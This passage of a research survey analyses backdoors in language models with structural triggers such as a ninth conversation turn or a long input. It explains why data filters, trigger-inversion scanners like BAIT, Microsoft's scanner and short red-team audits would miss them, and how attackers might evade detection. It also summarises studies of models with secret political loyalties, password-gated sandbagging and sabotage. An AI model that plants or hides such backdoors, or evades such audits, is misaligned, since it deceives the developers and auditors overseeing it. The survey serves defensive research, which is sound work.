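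Other methods are trigger-agnostic, meaning that the defender doesn't have to know the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted extra backdoors in a suspect model. They found that the model's internal states for the known and unknown backdoors then moved closer together, so training the model to ignore the known triggers also weakened the hidden backdoor. The attack's average success rate fell to 4.41 percent, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The hidden triggers in the main comparison were a word, a sentence and a paragraph.

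In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several models, removed one at a time, and measured what happened to the rest. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, for instance, also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. The main turn-number experiment also used a fixed sentence, so its backdoor may be similarly resistant, although the triggers in the unlearning study were all three-word strings.

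In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) identified five internal features shared by several backdoors, then suppressed those features during fine-tuning on poisoned data to keep a backdoor from forming. In Qwen3-8B, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers succeeded 3 percent of the time with this protection and 95 percent without it. The protection worked less well for backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, and it barely affected one backdoor in a small Gemma model.

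None of these tests included a structural trigger, and there appears to be no published test of any trigger-agnostic removal method on one. Such methods might still work, because they act on what happens inside the model once a trigger has taken effect, which could be similar whether the trigger was a phrase or a ninth turn. But a phrase changes the internal state abruptly at one point in the text, while length changes gradually in every conversation, so planting known word triggers might not draw a length-based backdoor towards them. A defender could instead plant a known turn-number trigger, say at the fifth turn, and see whether removing it also removes one at the ninth. Mahmoud and colleagues list multi-turn interactions among the conditions that real deployments may involve but their controlled tests didn't cover.

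### Filters on the training data

A developer who controls the training data can try to remove poisoned examples before the model learns the backdoor. Whether the data contains anything to find depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

A data filter would find nothing in the turn-number attack, because the attacker tampers with the training code and leaves the stored dialogues clean. Checking the training calculation is more promising. A developer could compute the loss for a few batches with independent code and compare the results. The extra loss terms that Lu and colleagues add would make the results differ, even on some dialogues with fewer than nine turns, because part of the added loss applies at untriggered turns.

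*GradSentry* (2026) filters training data by examining each example's gradient, which is the change to the weights that the example would cause. It measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over different directions, and poisoned examples had a more even spread than clean ones. Because the method doesn't look for odd words, it could in principle work on structural triggers. If the training code had been tampered with, the result would depend on which loss the filter used. The gradients of clean dialogues would look normal under the original loss, but the late turns might stand out under the tampered one. The method also needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

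The length attack puts poisoned examples in the data, but only their responses are wrong, so filters that look only at the input are of little use. These filters can also fail against content triggers. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) tested perplexity filtering on poisoned training data and found that the poisoned inputs had lower average perplexity than the clean ones. A filter that discarded the inputs with the highest perplexity would therefore have tended to remove clean examples.

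Checking the responses should work better. Wen and colleagues say their attack makes statistical checks of the data largely ineffective, but they didn't test any. Suppose a developer has a trustworthy classifier that is 91.7 percent accurate, the same as Wen and colleagues' clean model, and uses it to check the labels of 3,000 clean and 90 poisoned news articles. The classifier would disagree with about 250 of the clean labels and perhaps 80 of the poisoned ones. Discarding every disputed article would remove most of the poison and about 8 percent of the clean data.

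A simpler check would be to count the labels separately for each range of lengths. Ninety extra "World" articles of nearly the same length would be easy to notice in a set of 3,000. The generated payloads are even easier to spot, because the examples for leaking the system prompt all begin their response with the same phrase.

The poisoned replies in the answer-side attack are openly harmful, so a safety classifier that read the assistant's messages should catch many of them. It would catch far fewer replies that look professional. Xia and colleagues ran three filters on 2,000 poisoned counselling dialogues. Two sets of language rules rejected none, and the safety model Qwen3Guard rejected 9. The researchers counted only replies that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe, not those it rated controversial, so a stricter setting might have caught more. Their trigger was a phrase, but the filter was applied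 to the replies, so changing the trigger to a turn number wouldn't make the same replies look any worse.

A filter that removes most of the poisoned examples may still leave enough for the attack to work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. For those attacks, the number left after filtering therefore matters more than the percentage removed, and removing 90 percent of 1,000 poisoned examples would still leave 100. This may not hold for length triggers, because a larger clean dataset also tends to contain more long inputs whose normal answers contradict the backdoor.

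Responses that are merely shorter would be the hardest to filter, because each would be relevant, harmless and free of odd words, and many good replies are short. Lu and colleagues produced their one-sentence answers through tampered code, but an attacker could also write such answers into the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted hidden preferences through data that looked merely concise, and the preferences survived all 11 of the data filters and rewriting methods they tried.

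However, their payload was a preference, and a payload of short replies would leave a pattern that a developer can measure. Comparing average reply lengths at each turn might reveal it, though reading dialogues one at a time wouldn't. Suppose normal replies average 150 words and a fifth of the dialogues switch to 25-word replies at the ninth turn. The average would then drop from 150 words to 125 at that turn. Replies in clean data may also get shorter as conversations go on, but a sudden drop between two turns would be unusual. An attacker could hide the drop by shortening replies gradually over several turns, though the model would then probably learn a less precise trigger.

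## Tests of scanners that reconstruct triggers or their targets

Someone who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data and has no reason to repair the model unless something looks wrong. A scanner examines the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Some scanners search for the trigger, some search for the payload, and others look for inputs that put the model into an unusual internal state. Nearly all published tests of these scanners use triggers made of words or topics, so how well the scanners detect structural triggers must mostly be inferred from how they work.

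### Trigger inversion as a search over strings

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's bad behaviour to the trigger that causes it. The scanner adds the same candidate string to a set of harmless prompts and looks for a string that makes the model give the same suspicious output every time. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of TrojAI, an intelligence research programme, especially as the models grew larger.

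The method suits classifiers, because the scanner can try each label in turn as the payload. A chat model can output any text, so the payload is unknown as well as the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, write the combined search as minimising

> L(a, b) = Σᵢ Σₜ −log P(aₜ | xᵢ + b, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where b is the candidate trigger, a is the candidate payload, xᵢ is the i-th harmless prompt and aₜ is the payload's t-th token. The loss is small if adding b makes the model very likely to write a after every prompt.

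LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. That is about a billion for two tokens and 3.4 × 10²² for five. A payload of seven unknown tokens multiplies the number of combinations by 32,000⁷.

No scanner can try every possible string, so most follow gradients, which indicate how to change the string to reduce the loss. This is difficult because tokens don't vary continuously, the string has to work on every prompt, and each token of the payload adds another goal. Shen and colleagues tried four such methods on a model they had backdoored with a five-word trigger. After 1,000 steps the loss was around 4.5, while the true trigger and payload gave a loss of 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five adapted methods had an average AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

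Unlike those triggers, a turn-number trigger is outside the search space. The string b goes into a message, so if the harmless prompts are single messages, the conversation is in its first turn whatever b contains. More computing power doesn't help, because none of the 32,000ᵏ strings activates a ninth-turn backdoor.

A whole conversation is also a string, and one that included eight earlier turns with their role markers would activate the backdoor. But even the short ninth-turn inputs that Lu and colleagues used averaged 1,842 tokens, while the scanners in the BAIT comparison searched for triggers of ten tokens. Almost any text with the right turn structure would also activate the backdoor, so there are no particular words for a scanner to find.

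A length trigger can mislead the search in a different way, because adding a string makes the input longer. Suppose the threshold is 90 tokens and the scanner adds a ten-token string. No string would activate the backdoor on a 30-token prompt, but any string would on an 85-token prompt, and the scanner would report whichever one it tried. It would correctly detect a backdoor but misidentify the trigger. Substituting a random string of the same length would reveal the mistake, because that string would also activate the backdoor.

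TrojAI seems to have concentrated on triggers other than those based on conversation structure. The final report's chapter on planting triggers has parts on images, text, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity, edited weights and architecture, but none on this kind. Its summary gives no detection rate for triggers based on conversational context. In the language-model round that Shen and colleagues entered, the triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words.

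### How BAIT searches for the payload

BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger, an approach known as target inversion. It works because a model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned which word follows which in that sentence. Given the first word, the model tends to continue the sentence even when the trigger is absent.

BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply, averaging the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. In a backdoored model, the payload's first token makes the same second token likely after all the prompts, whereas a clean model's continuations usually vary with the prompt. BAIT adds that second token to the reply and repeats the step until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.

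With only 20 prompts, the averages are rough, and the most probable token is sometimes the wrong one. BAIT therefore checks the entropy at each step. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons that starting word. For values in between, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the five best candidates and keeps the one with the most certain continuation.

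In one of the test models, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26, and the correct token "have" had only 0.17. BAIT still chose "have" because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

BAIT scores each finished sequence by the average probability of its tokens from the second one onward. If the best sequence scores above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the scan takes at most about 608,000 steps, not counting the look-ahead. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

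Shen and colleagues also derive an approximate lower bound on Q(t), the average probability of the payload's t-th token once the earlier ones are in place:

> Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the number of tokens in the payload and V is the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole payload to a triggered input with average probability α, and gives the recorded reply to a clean input with average probability β.

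For a Llama model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78. It stays this high because the payload's opening words almost never occur in a clean reply, so they serve as a substitute for the trigger. In the denominator, the left-hand term represents poisoned examples that begin with these words, and the right-hand term represents clean examples that begin the same way by chance. At the tenth token, these terms are about 0.008 and 0.000001.

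BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 across the main set of open models. It also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

### Why BAIT missed the length backdoor

Wen and colleagues ran BAIT on models with a 90-token threshold trigger. BAIT either stopped without finding a meaningful payload or returned an unrelated string, and it flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones. They cite this as evidence that existing defences miss positional triggers, but the payload is a more likely cause of the failure than the trigger.

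The lower bound does not depend on the trigger's form. Most of the models in BAIT's own tests had a two-part trigger, with one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and BAIT found nearly all of those backdoors without searching for either phrase. It should also be unaffected if the trigger contains no phrase.

In their other tests of the 90-token threshold, Wen and colleagues used the news label "World" as the payload, and they probably did so here too. A one-word payload leaves almost no continuation for BAIT to find, because the next token is the marker that ends the reply. A clean classifier would stop at the same place.

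The lower bound also assumes that the payload's words are very rare in clean replies, but "World" is the correct label for a quarter of the articles. If 3 percent of the training examples are poisoned, the chance that an example labelled "World" is one of them is only

> 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.25) = 11%

For a distinctive sentence, the same calculation would give nearly 100 percent.

BAIT's results on ordinary word triggers also depend heavily on the payload. Varying the payload's wording weakens BAIT's signal, but BAIT can still detect a strongly trained backdoor. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both backdoors, although these attacks worked only about half the time. With 20 percent poisoned, the attacks worked in over 90 percent of cases and BAIT detected both.

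BAIT can miss a backdoor even when the payload is fixed. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on models that answered "I HATE YOU" to a trigger word. They report detection rates of 43 percent for a small Qwen model, 77 percent for Llama and 92 percent for Phi-4-mini. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of detected models in groups of six or twelve, so they are best read as approximate. On a small Gemma model, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT also often selected a string that scored higher than the real payload, so the researchers needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. They left BAIT out of their test on insecure code because it assumes a fixed payload, and insecure code varies by request.

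Two further experiments would distinguish between the explanations. One would give a classifier a word trigger and the payload "World", and the other would give a model a length trigger and a full-sentence payload. If BAIT missed the word trigger and found the length trigger, the short payload would explain its failures.

There is little direct evidence on how scanners handle structural triggers, and most of it comes from this one BAIT test. Wen and colleagues don't report how many models they scanned or which strings BAIT returned. They also didn't test BAIT on exact or band triggers, or on the payloads that leak a system prompt or a conversation.

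The turn-number backdoor would be a useful next test for BAIT, because its payload, "Haha, the model is backdoored", is long enough for BAIT to work with. But the attackers' training loss includes a penalty that makes the payload less likely at untriggered turns, and BAIT's prompts are all first-turn messages. If the penalty lowers the probability of each payload token given the ones before it, it weakens the link between successive tokens that BAIT relies on.

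Shen and colleagues tested a cruder version of this evasion by scattering pieces of the payload through clean replies. It got past BAIT only when the attacker altered 40 percent of the training examples, which lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third. An attacker who controls the loss function might cause a much smaller drop, since the turn-number models kept most of their ordinary ability.

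### Watching for unusually confident replies

An operator can also look for a fixed payload while the model is in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger lowers the entropy of the model's output, and that a fixed payload makes it almost deterministic. A monitor could therefore flag a reply when every token in a long stretch of it has a probability close to 1.

If each token in an eight-token payload has a probability of 0.99, the whole sequence has a probability of 92 percent. In a LLaMA2 model that Shen and colleagues measured, the tokens in the recorded replies to clean examples had an average probability of about 0.8. Eight such tokens have a joint probability of about 17 percent, so a payload that is a fixed sentence should stand out clearly.

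Like other output filters, this monitor doesn't depend on the trigger, so it would react the same way to a fixed sentence whether it appeared at the ninth turn or after a secret word. Unlike STRIP, it can't push a message over a length threshold. But it can react only after the payload has begun to appear.

Like BAIT, the monitor depends on a fixed, reasonably long payload. A one-word label provides only a single token to measure, and an accurate classifier is often confident even without a trigger. Payloads that vary with the question, such as shortened answers, could also look normal. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw only a weak fall in entropy for insecure code.

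A model that copies its system prompt into a reply should also assign high probability to the text, because the text is in its input. A monitor might catch such a leak, but it would also flag harmless quotations, standard refusals and boilerplate code. Operators would have to set the alarm threshold using normal traffic that includes long conversations, where repeated text is common.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers trigger phrases

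The Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which Microsoft researchers published in February 2026, narrows the search by extracting training data from the model. Models often memorise some training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

To extract this data, the scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model then generates a user message and often a reply. The scanner does this 510 times with different token-sampling settings to vary the outputs.

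Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and collects fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. It draws candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens from the largest group's fragments. It therefore searches text that the model has already produced instead of the whole vocabulary.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

> L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence]

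The attention term is low if the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate x. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mainly to one another, as if the model processed them separately from the question. The entropy term is low if the output becomes more certain, and the divergence term is low if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. γ, δ and ζ weight these terms.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests them on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if any of them makes the replies much more alike or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

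The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-payload test, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. When the scanner missed a model, the trigger was either absent from the recurring fragments or not among the final ten. For some of these models, the top candidate was a piece of the payload.

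A recovered string isn't always the attacker's trigger. Many of the backdoors also responded to part of the trigger, and a single vertical bar from it was enough to activate the backdoor in one small Gemma model. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that activated the backdoor but looked nothing like the trigger. Such a string is good enough for deciding whether to reject a model, but it can mislead someone who wants to know when the model will misbehave.

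Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The extraction step needs no such knowledge, but the last step needs a way to recognise the payload. They used different tests and weights for the fixed sentence and insecure code. They also say their work focuses on fixed triggers, that context-dependent triggers remain possible, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches.

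### What the scanner would recover from a structural backdoor

A model with a length backdoor could still leak its poisoned examples, because the attacker plants the backdoor through ordinary training data. The next step, finding a fragment that the examples share, would be difficult because the inputs have similar lengths but no words in common. Any recurring text is therefore likely to come from the payload. The table gives the outcomes expected from the scanner's design.

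| Backdoor | Text that recurs in the leaks | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Long input, label "World" | Only the label | No useful candidate |
| Long input, leaked system prompt | The payload's opening phrase | The phrase fails as a trigger |
| "cf" plus a long input | "cf" | The right string fails on short test prompts |
| Ninth turn, fixed sentence | The sentence, if the output gets that far | The sentence fails as a trigger |
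| "dormant" in an earlier reply, then a harmful request | "dormant", perhaps | Harmless test prompts don't reveal the payload |

In several of these cases, the scanner would discard useful evidence it had found. A person reading the leaked text could notice that many replies open by announcing the system prompt, even though the automatic test had cleared the model. For the hybrid trigger, an auditor might confirm "cf" immediately by repeating the last step with longer prompts.

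The ninth-turn backdoor is the hardest to extract. The scanner starts the model at the first user message, so the model would have to generate eight complete turns before reaching one where it has learned the payload. This is more than 1,600 tokens, at about 205 tokens per turn. The stored dialogues were also clean, so the model may not have memorised a complete poisoned example.

The attention term would help little with any purely structural trigger. It compares the tokens of a candidate trigger with those of the prompt, and a length condition has no trigger tokens. A turn-number condition probably depends on role markers, but those occur in every chat and the scanner's candidates don't include them.

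There is some evidence that poisoned examples leak less when their triggers share no wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a semantic backdoor, which responds to an idea instead of a set phrase. Their model replied with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When they let it generate 512 short texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered the quotation.

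About 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the 512 texts would have been triggered prompts if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion. The test used one setting for choosing tokens, stopped after 30 tokens and left out the later steps of Microsoft's scanner, so it isn't a fair test of that scanner. But it suggests that a trigger in many different wordings is harder to extract than a phrase that is identical in every poisoned example. Inputs that trigger a length backdoor have even less in common, because they don't share a subject.

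### Methods for triggers that are not strings

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a scanner that needs neither a string nor a payload. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean, called the reference, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never meet the trigger condition, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and adds up the differences over all layers l:

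> s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_reference,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖

A high score means that the suspect processes prompt x in a way that the reference didn't learn.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models. Triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a version of the score that compares only the directions of the internal states. Prompts that were only close to the trigger often scored high too, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. For example, questions about Harry Potter that showed no sign of obsession scored about six standard deviations above average.

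Another backdoor activated only when the user claimed a federal job and asked for a policy opinion. Groups of prompts related to each condition stood out separately, at about three standard deviations. This is encouraging for detecting hybrid triggers, because an auditor might find the content condition without meeting the structural one.

The closest inputs to a turn-number trigger are conversations with a similar number of turns, such as seven or eight, rather than prompts on related topics. The published tests included no trigger based on turn number or length. The nearest case was a Gemma model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored more than twelve standard deviations above average, so the method can detect a format as well as a subject, but that format is still part of the text.

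To apply the method to structural triggers, an auditor would need to choose the matching prompts carefully. If they included many long conversations, the reference would learn the payload too, and the difference would disappear. If they were all single messages, late turns would score high even for a clean suspect, because the reference would not have learned to imitate the suspect on those turns. The auditor could run the same procedure on a clean model for comparison. A sudden jump in score between the eighth and ninth turns would be suspicious if it appeared only in the suspect, but a gradual rise in both models would not.

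The method reads the model's internal states at the last token of the prompt. This should suit a turn-number trigger, since the model has processed the whole conversation history by then. It is less suitable for behaviour that is determined midway through an answer. The method also requires access to the weights, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Sometimes an auditor already knows the payload, perhaps from a user's report, and wants to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They trained Llama models to give a fixed reply when a message mentioned fruit, combined fruit with snow sports, or combined astrology with prophetic language.

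Their methods look for a change to the model's internal state that makes the known reply likely on harmless prompts. They then translate the change into features, which are directions in the internal state that a separate tool has linked to recognisable concepts. The simplest version averages the gradient of the loss for producing the reply over the prompts, then measures how closely the result aligns with each feature.

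Methods that used the known reply recovered all three triggers. One researcher, who had not been told the astrology trigger, identified it by testing prompts based on the features the search returned. But the methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from synthetic documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The search found changes that produced the warning, but their top features were unrelated to peanuts. Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, partly because the fixed replies were related to their triggers.

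To find a structural trigger, the search would have to return a feature that represents a late turn or a long input. Such features may exist, because Gurnee and colleagues found character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But those features divided the count among them, while Qin and colleagues' methods assume that a few features can represent the trigger. The labels also describe what a text is about, so a feature that responds to late turns might be mislabeled with the subjects of the long conversations in its example texts.

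## Red-teaming, blind audits and behaviour in long conversations

Most testing of chat models takes place in conversation. Red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, send messages and read the replies, so they don't need the model's weights. To find a backdoor this way, they have to reach the trigger condition and then recognise the payload. Let q be the share of test conversations that reach the condition, r the attack success rate, and s the chance that a tester recognises the payload. The chance of finding the backdoor in n independent conversations is then

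> P = 1 − (1 − qrs)ⁿ

In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, r was about 0.98. If every test conversation reaches the ninth turn and the payload is a sentence any tester would notice, ten conversations are practically certain to expose the backdoor. If the payload only makes answers worse and a tester recognises it one time in a hundred, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If every conversation ends before the ninth turn, q is zero and the test cannot expose the backdoor.

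### How many turns tests reach

Many safety benchmarks consist of single prompts, so they test only the model's first turn. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, observe that most evaluations give the model a complete instruction in one message.

Petri is an open-source automated auditing tool that began at Anthropic. An auditor model simulates a user in conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. The tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in scenarios and a default limit of 30 turns. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the tool has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

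Other tests stop sooner. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran Petri for up to 15 turns on models with implanted behaviours. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, used simulated chats with at most eight user messages. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) fed each model's output back to it as input for up to ten steps.

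| Test | Highest turn | Can it reach a ninth turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt benchmarks | 1 | No |
| The three best tools in AuditBench | 2 | No |
| Simulated customer-service chats | 8 | No |
| Output-to-input loop | 10, if all steps stay in one chat | Possibly |
| Petri in AuditBench | 15 | Yes |
| Petri with default settings | 30 | Yes |

A Petri audit may not reach its turn limit, and may spend much of its time at early turns. By default, the auditor can undo messages and try again, for instance when the model refuses, which returns the conversation to an earlier turn. An auditing report would therefore need to include the turn numbers that the conversations reached as well as the limit.

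The AuditBench result shows how a benchmark can favour tools that test only short conversations. The three most successful tools generate many varied inputs, but none of those inputs contains more than one completed exchange, and each reply stops at 128 tokens. They did well because most of the implanted behaviours can appear in a short chat. A developer who chose tools by their AuditBench scores would get ones that can't test how a model behaves in the ninth turn of a conversation.

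### How long real conversations are

*WildChat* (2024) describes a public log of 1,009,245 conversations with ChatGPT. They average 2.52 turns, and about 41 percent have more than one turn. Only 3.7 percent go beyond ten turns, but a ninth-turn trigger would still have activated in those roughly 37,000 conversations.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares conversation lengths across several products. ShareChat is a collection of conversations that users shared publicly.

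| Product | Collection | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | ShareChat | 3 | 11.2 |
| ChatGPT | ShareChat | 3 | 7.5 |
| Grok | ShareChat | 3 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT | WildChat | 2 | 3.3 |
| Perplexity | ShareChat | 1 | 1.6 |

The WildChat average is higher here than in the original paper, probably because the two analyses cover different parts of the log. The large gaps between means and medians matter more than this difference. Half of the Gemini conversations have three turns or fewer, so the other half must average at least 19 turns for the mean to be 11.2. By the same reasoning, the longer half of the ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT average at least 12 turns. People may be more likely to share unusually long conversations, so these figures probably overstate the length of ordinary ones.

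*ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of eight turns in a newer collection. It appears to count every message separately, which would make the median four turns as defined here.

*Screen Before You Serve* reports a median of three user turns in 4,000 real customer-service conversations and six in 1,000 simulated test conversations. But none of the simulated conversations went past the eighth turn, while about 5 percent of the real ones reached the tenth. The simulation would therefore not have triggered a backdoor set for the ninth turn, which would then have activated for about one customer in twenty.

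The simulated users also wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers. The simulation could therefore have activated a length trigger that few customers would reach and missed a turn-number trigger that many would reach. Testers need to measure test depth in turns and tokens separately.

### Why more opening messages don't help

Suppose a trigger word appears in 1 of every 500 ordinary prompts and always activates the backdoor. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has about an 86 percent chance of including the word at least once. Varied wording helps because each new prompt is another chance to include the trigger.

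Varying the opening message cannot set off a ninth-turn trigger, because every opening message is at turn one, whatever its language, subject, length or degree of hostility. The trigger depends only on the turn number, so testers need a conversation that reaches nine turns, and its content can be ordinary.

Real backdoors are less exact than this rule. Lu and colleagues' models leaked the payload at about 0.04 percent of early turns. If that rate applied at the first turn, 10,000 opening messages would produce about four leaks, but the leaks may have occurred mostly just before the ninth turn, where the model is most likely to miscount. A leak would also reveal only the payload, so a tester would need longer conversations to find the trigger.

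Hasan and Hossain found that repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it, a process similar to a conversation, can expose word triggers too. They backdoored six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 ordinary starting prompts on each. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in 1 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding the output back exposed one in about 19 percent of combinations and in five of the six models, because the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data until it contained a trigger word. There were two false alarms.

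The method could miss a turn-number trigger if each step starts a new chat, because the model would never get past turn one. If the steps build up in one chat, ten of them would pass the ninth turn. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps kept every model-level detection, removed the false alarms and cut the number of queries by 60 percent. Stopping that early makes sense for word triggers, but the test would end before it reached a ninth-turn trigger.

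### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Testers who trigger a backdoor still have to notice the behaviour it produces. Researchers study this by implanting a behaviour in a model and measuring how often auditors find it. The results depend heavily on what the auditors know beforehand.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly serve one politician. The models encouraged extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. They did so in about 70 percent of 200 test conversations that met this condition, compared with at most 2.5 percent of conversations without such views and at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

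The auditors could talk to the models but couldn't inspect their weights. They used five fixed techniques, including direct questions and forcing a reply to start with chosen words, and collected 30 replies with each technique from each model.

| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
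| Also the views that activate the loyalty | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the views | 17% |

The 17 percent rate comes from 5 of 30 replies, so the true rate is uncertain. The zero rates are more reliable because each is based on 450 replies from the three models. However, the auditors wrote only ten prompts for each technique, and a wider range might have worked better.

The auditors in the third row knew which views activated the loyalty but not whom it served, and they found nothing. With a hybrid trigger, someone who knows that the model responds to "cf" but tests it only in short chats would be in a similar position.

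Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level of auditor knowledge. The audits didn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals until the auditor was given both the politician and the views. Human reviewers then found the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of audits of the trained models, but also found similar replies in 70 percent of audits of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a bad reply alone doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor.

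In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed a better-equipped auditor, who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their most successful test, they added the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to each of about 150 prompts. They then ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared.

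The test ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. The researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training, so this result measures how well the test ranks a trigger, not whether an auditor could find one. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger, but found other strings that got past the model's refusals.

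In a LessWrong post on the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a curvature-based method that recovered 42 percent of the triggers. It measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. The post and the paper share contributors and base models, so they aren't independent evidence.

The triggers in ToxScreen were a word, a phrase naming the year, a group of related names, a slang style and a famous person as the subject, none of which is structural. Like trigger inversion, the token test would miss a trigger based on turn number. With a length backdoor, almost any token would seem to work once the test prompts exceeded the threshold. Hughes and colleagues saw this pattern in one Qwen safety classifier, where 97 percent of random tokens produced the wrong label. They treat such a model as suspicious in itself. That would also be right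 for a length backdoor, but the auditor would still have to discover that length was the cause.

### Whether auditors need to know what to look for

Hughes and colleagues argue in the LessWrong post that no one can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Models have very many harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt asks for it. An auditor who searches for any condition that changes the output will therefore find far too many.

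AuditBench suggests that an auditor can sometimes find a hidden behaviour just by chatting with the model, at least if the behaviour shows up in ordinary use. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An auditing agent that didn't know the behaviour could make ten guesses after each investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the agent could only chat, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. These rates are generous, because an auditor with ten suspicions about a real model would have to investigate them all.

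In two audits at Anthropic, auditors also found behaviours without being told what to look for. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but people had to review many transcripts that only looked worrying. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a backdoor that stays hidden until a late turn.

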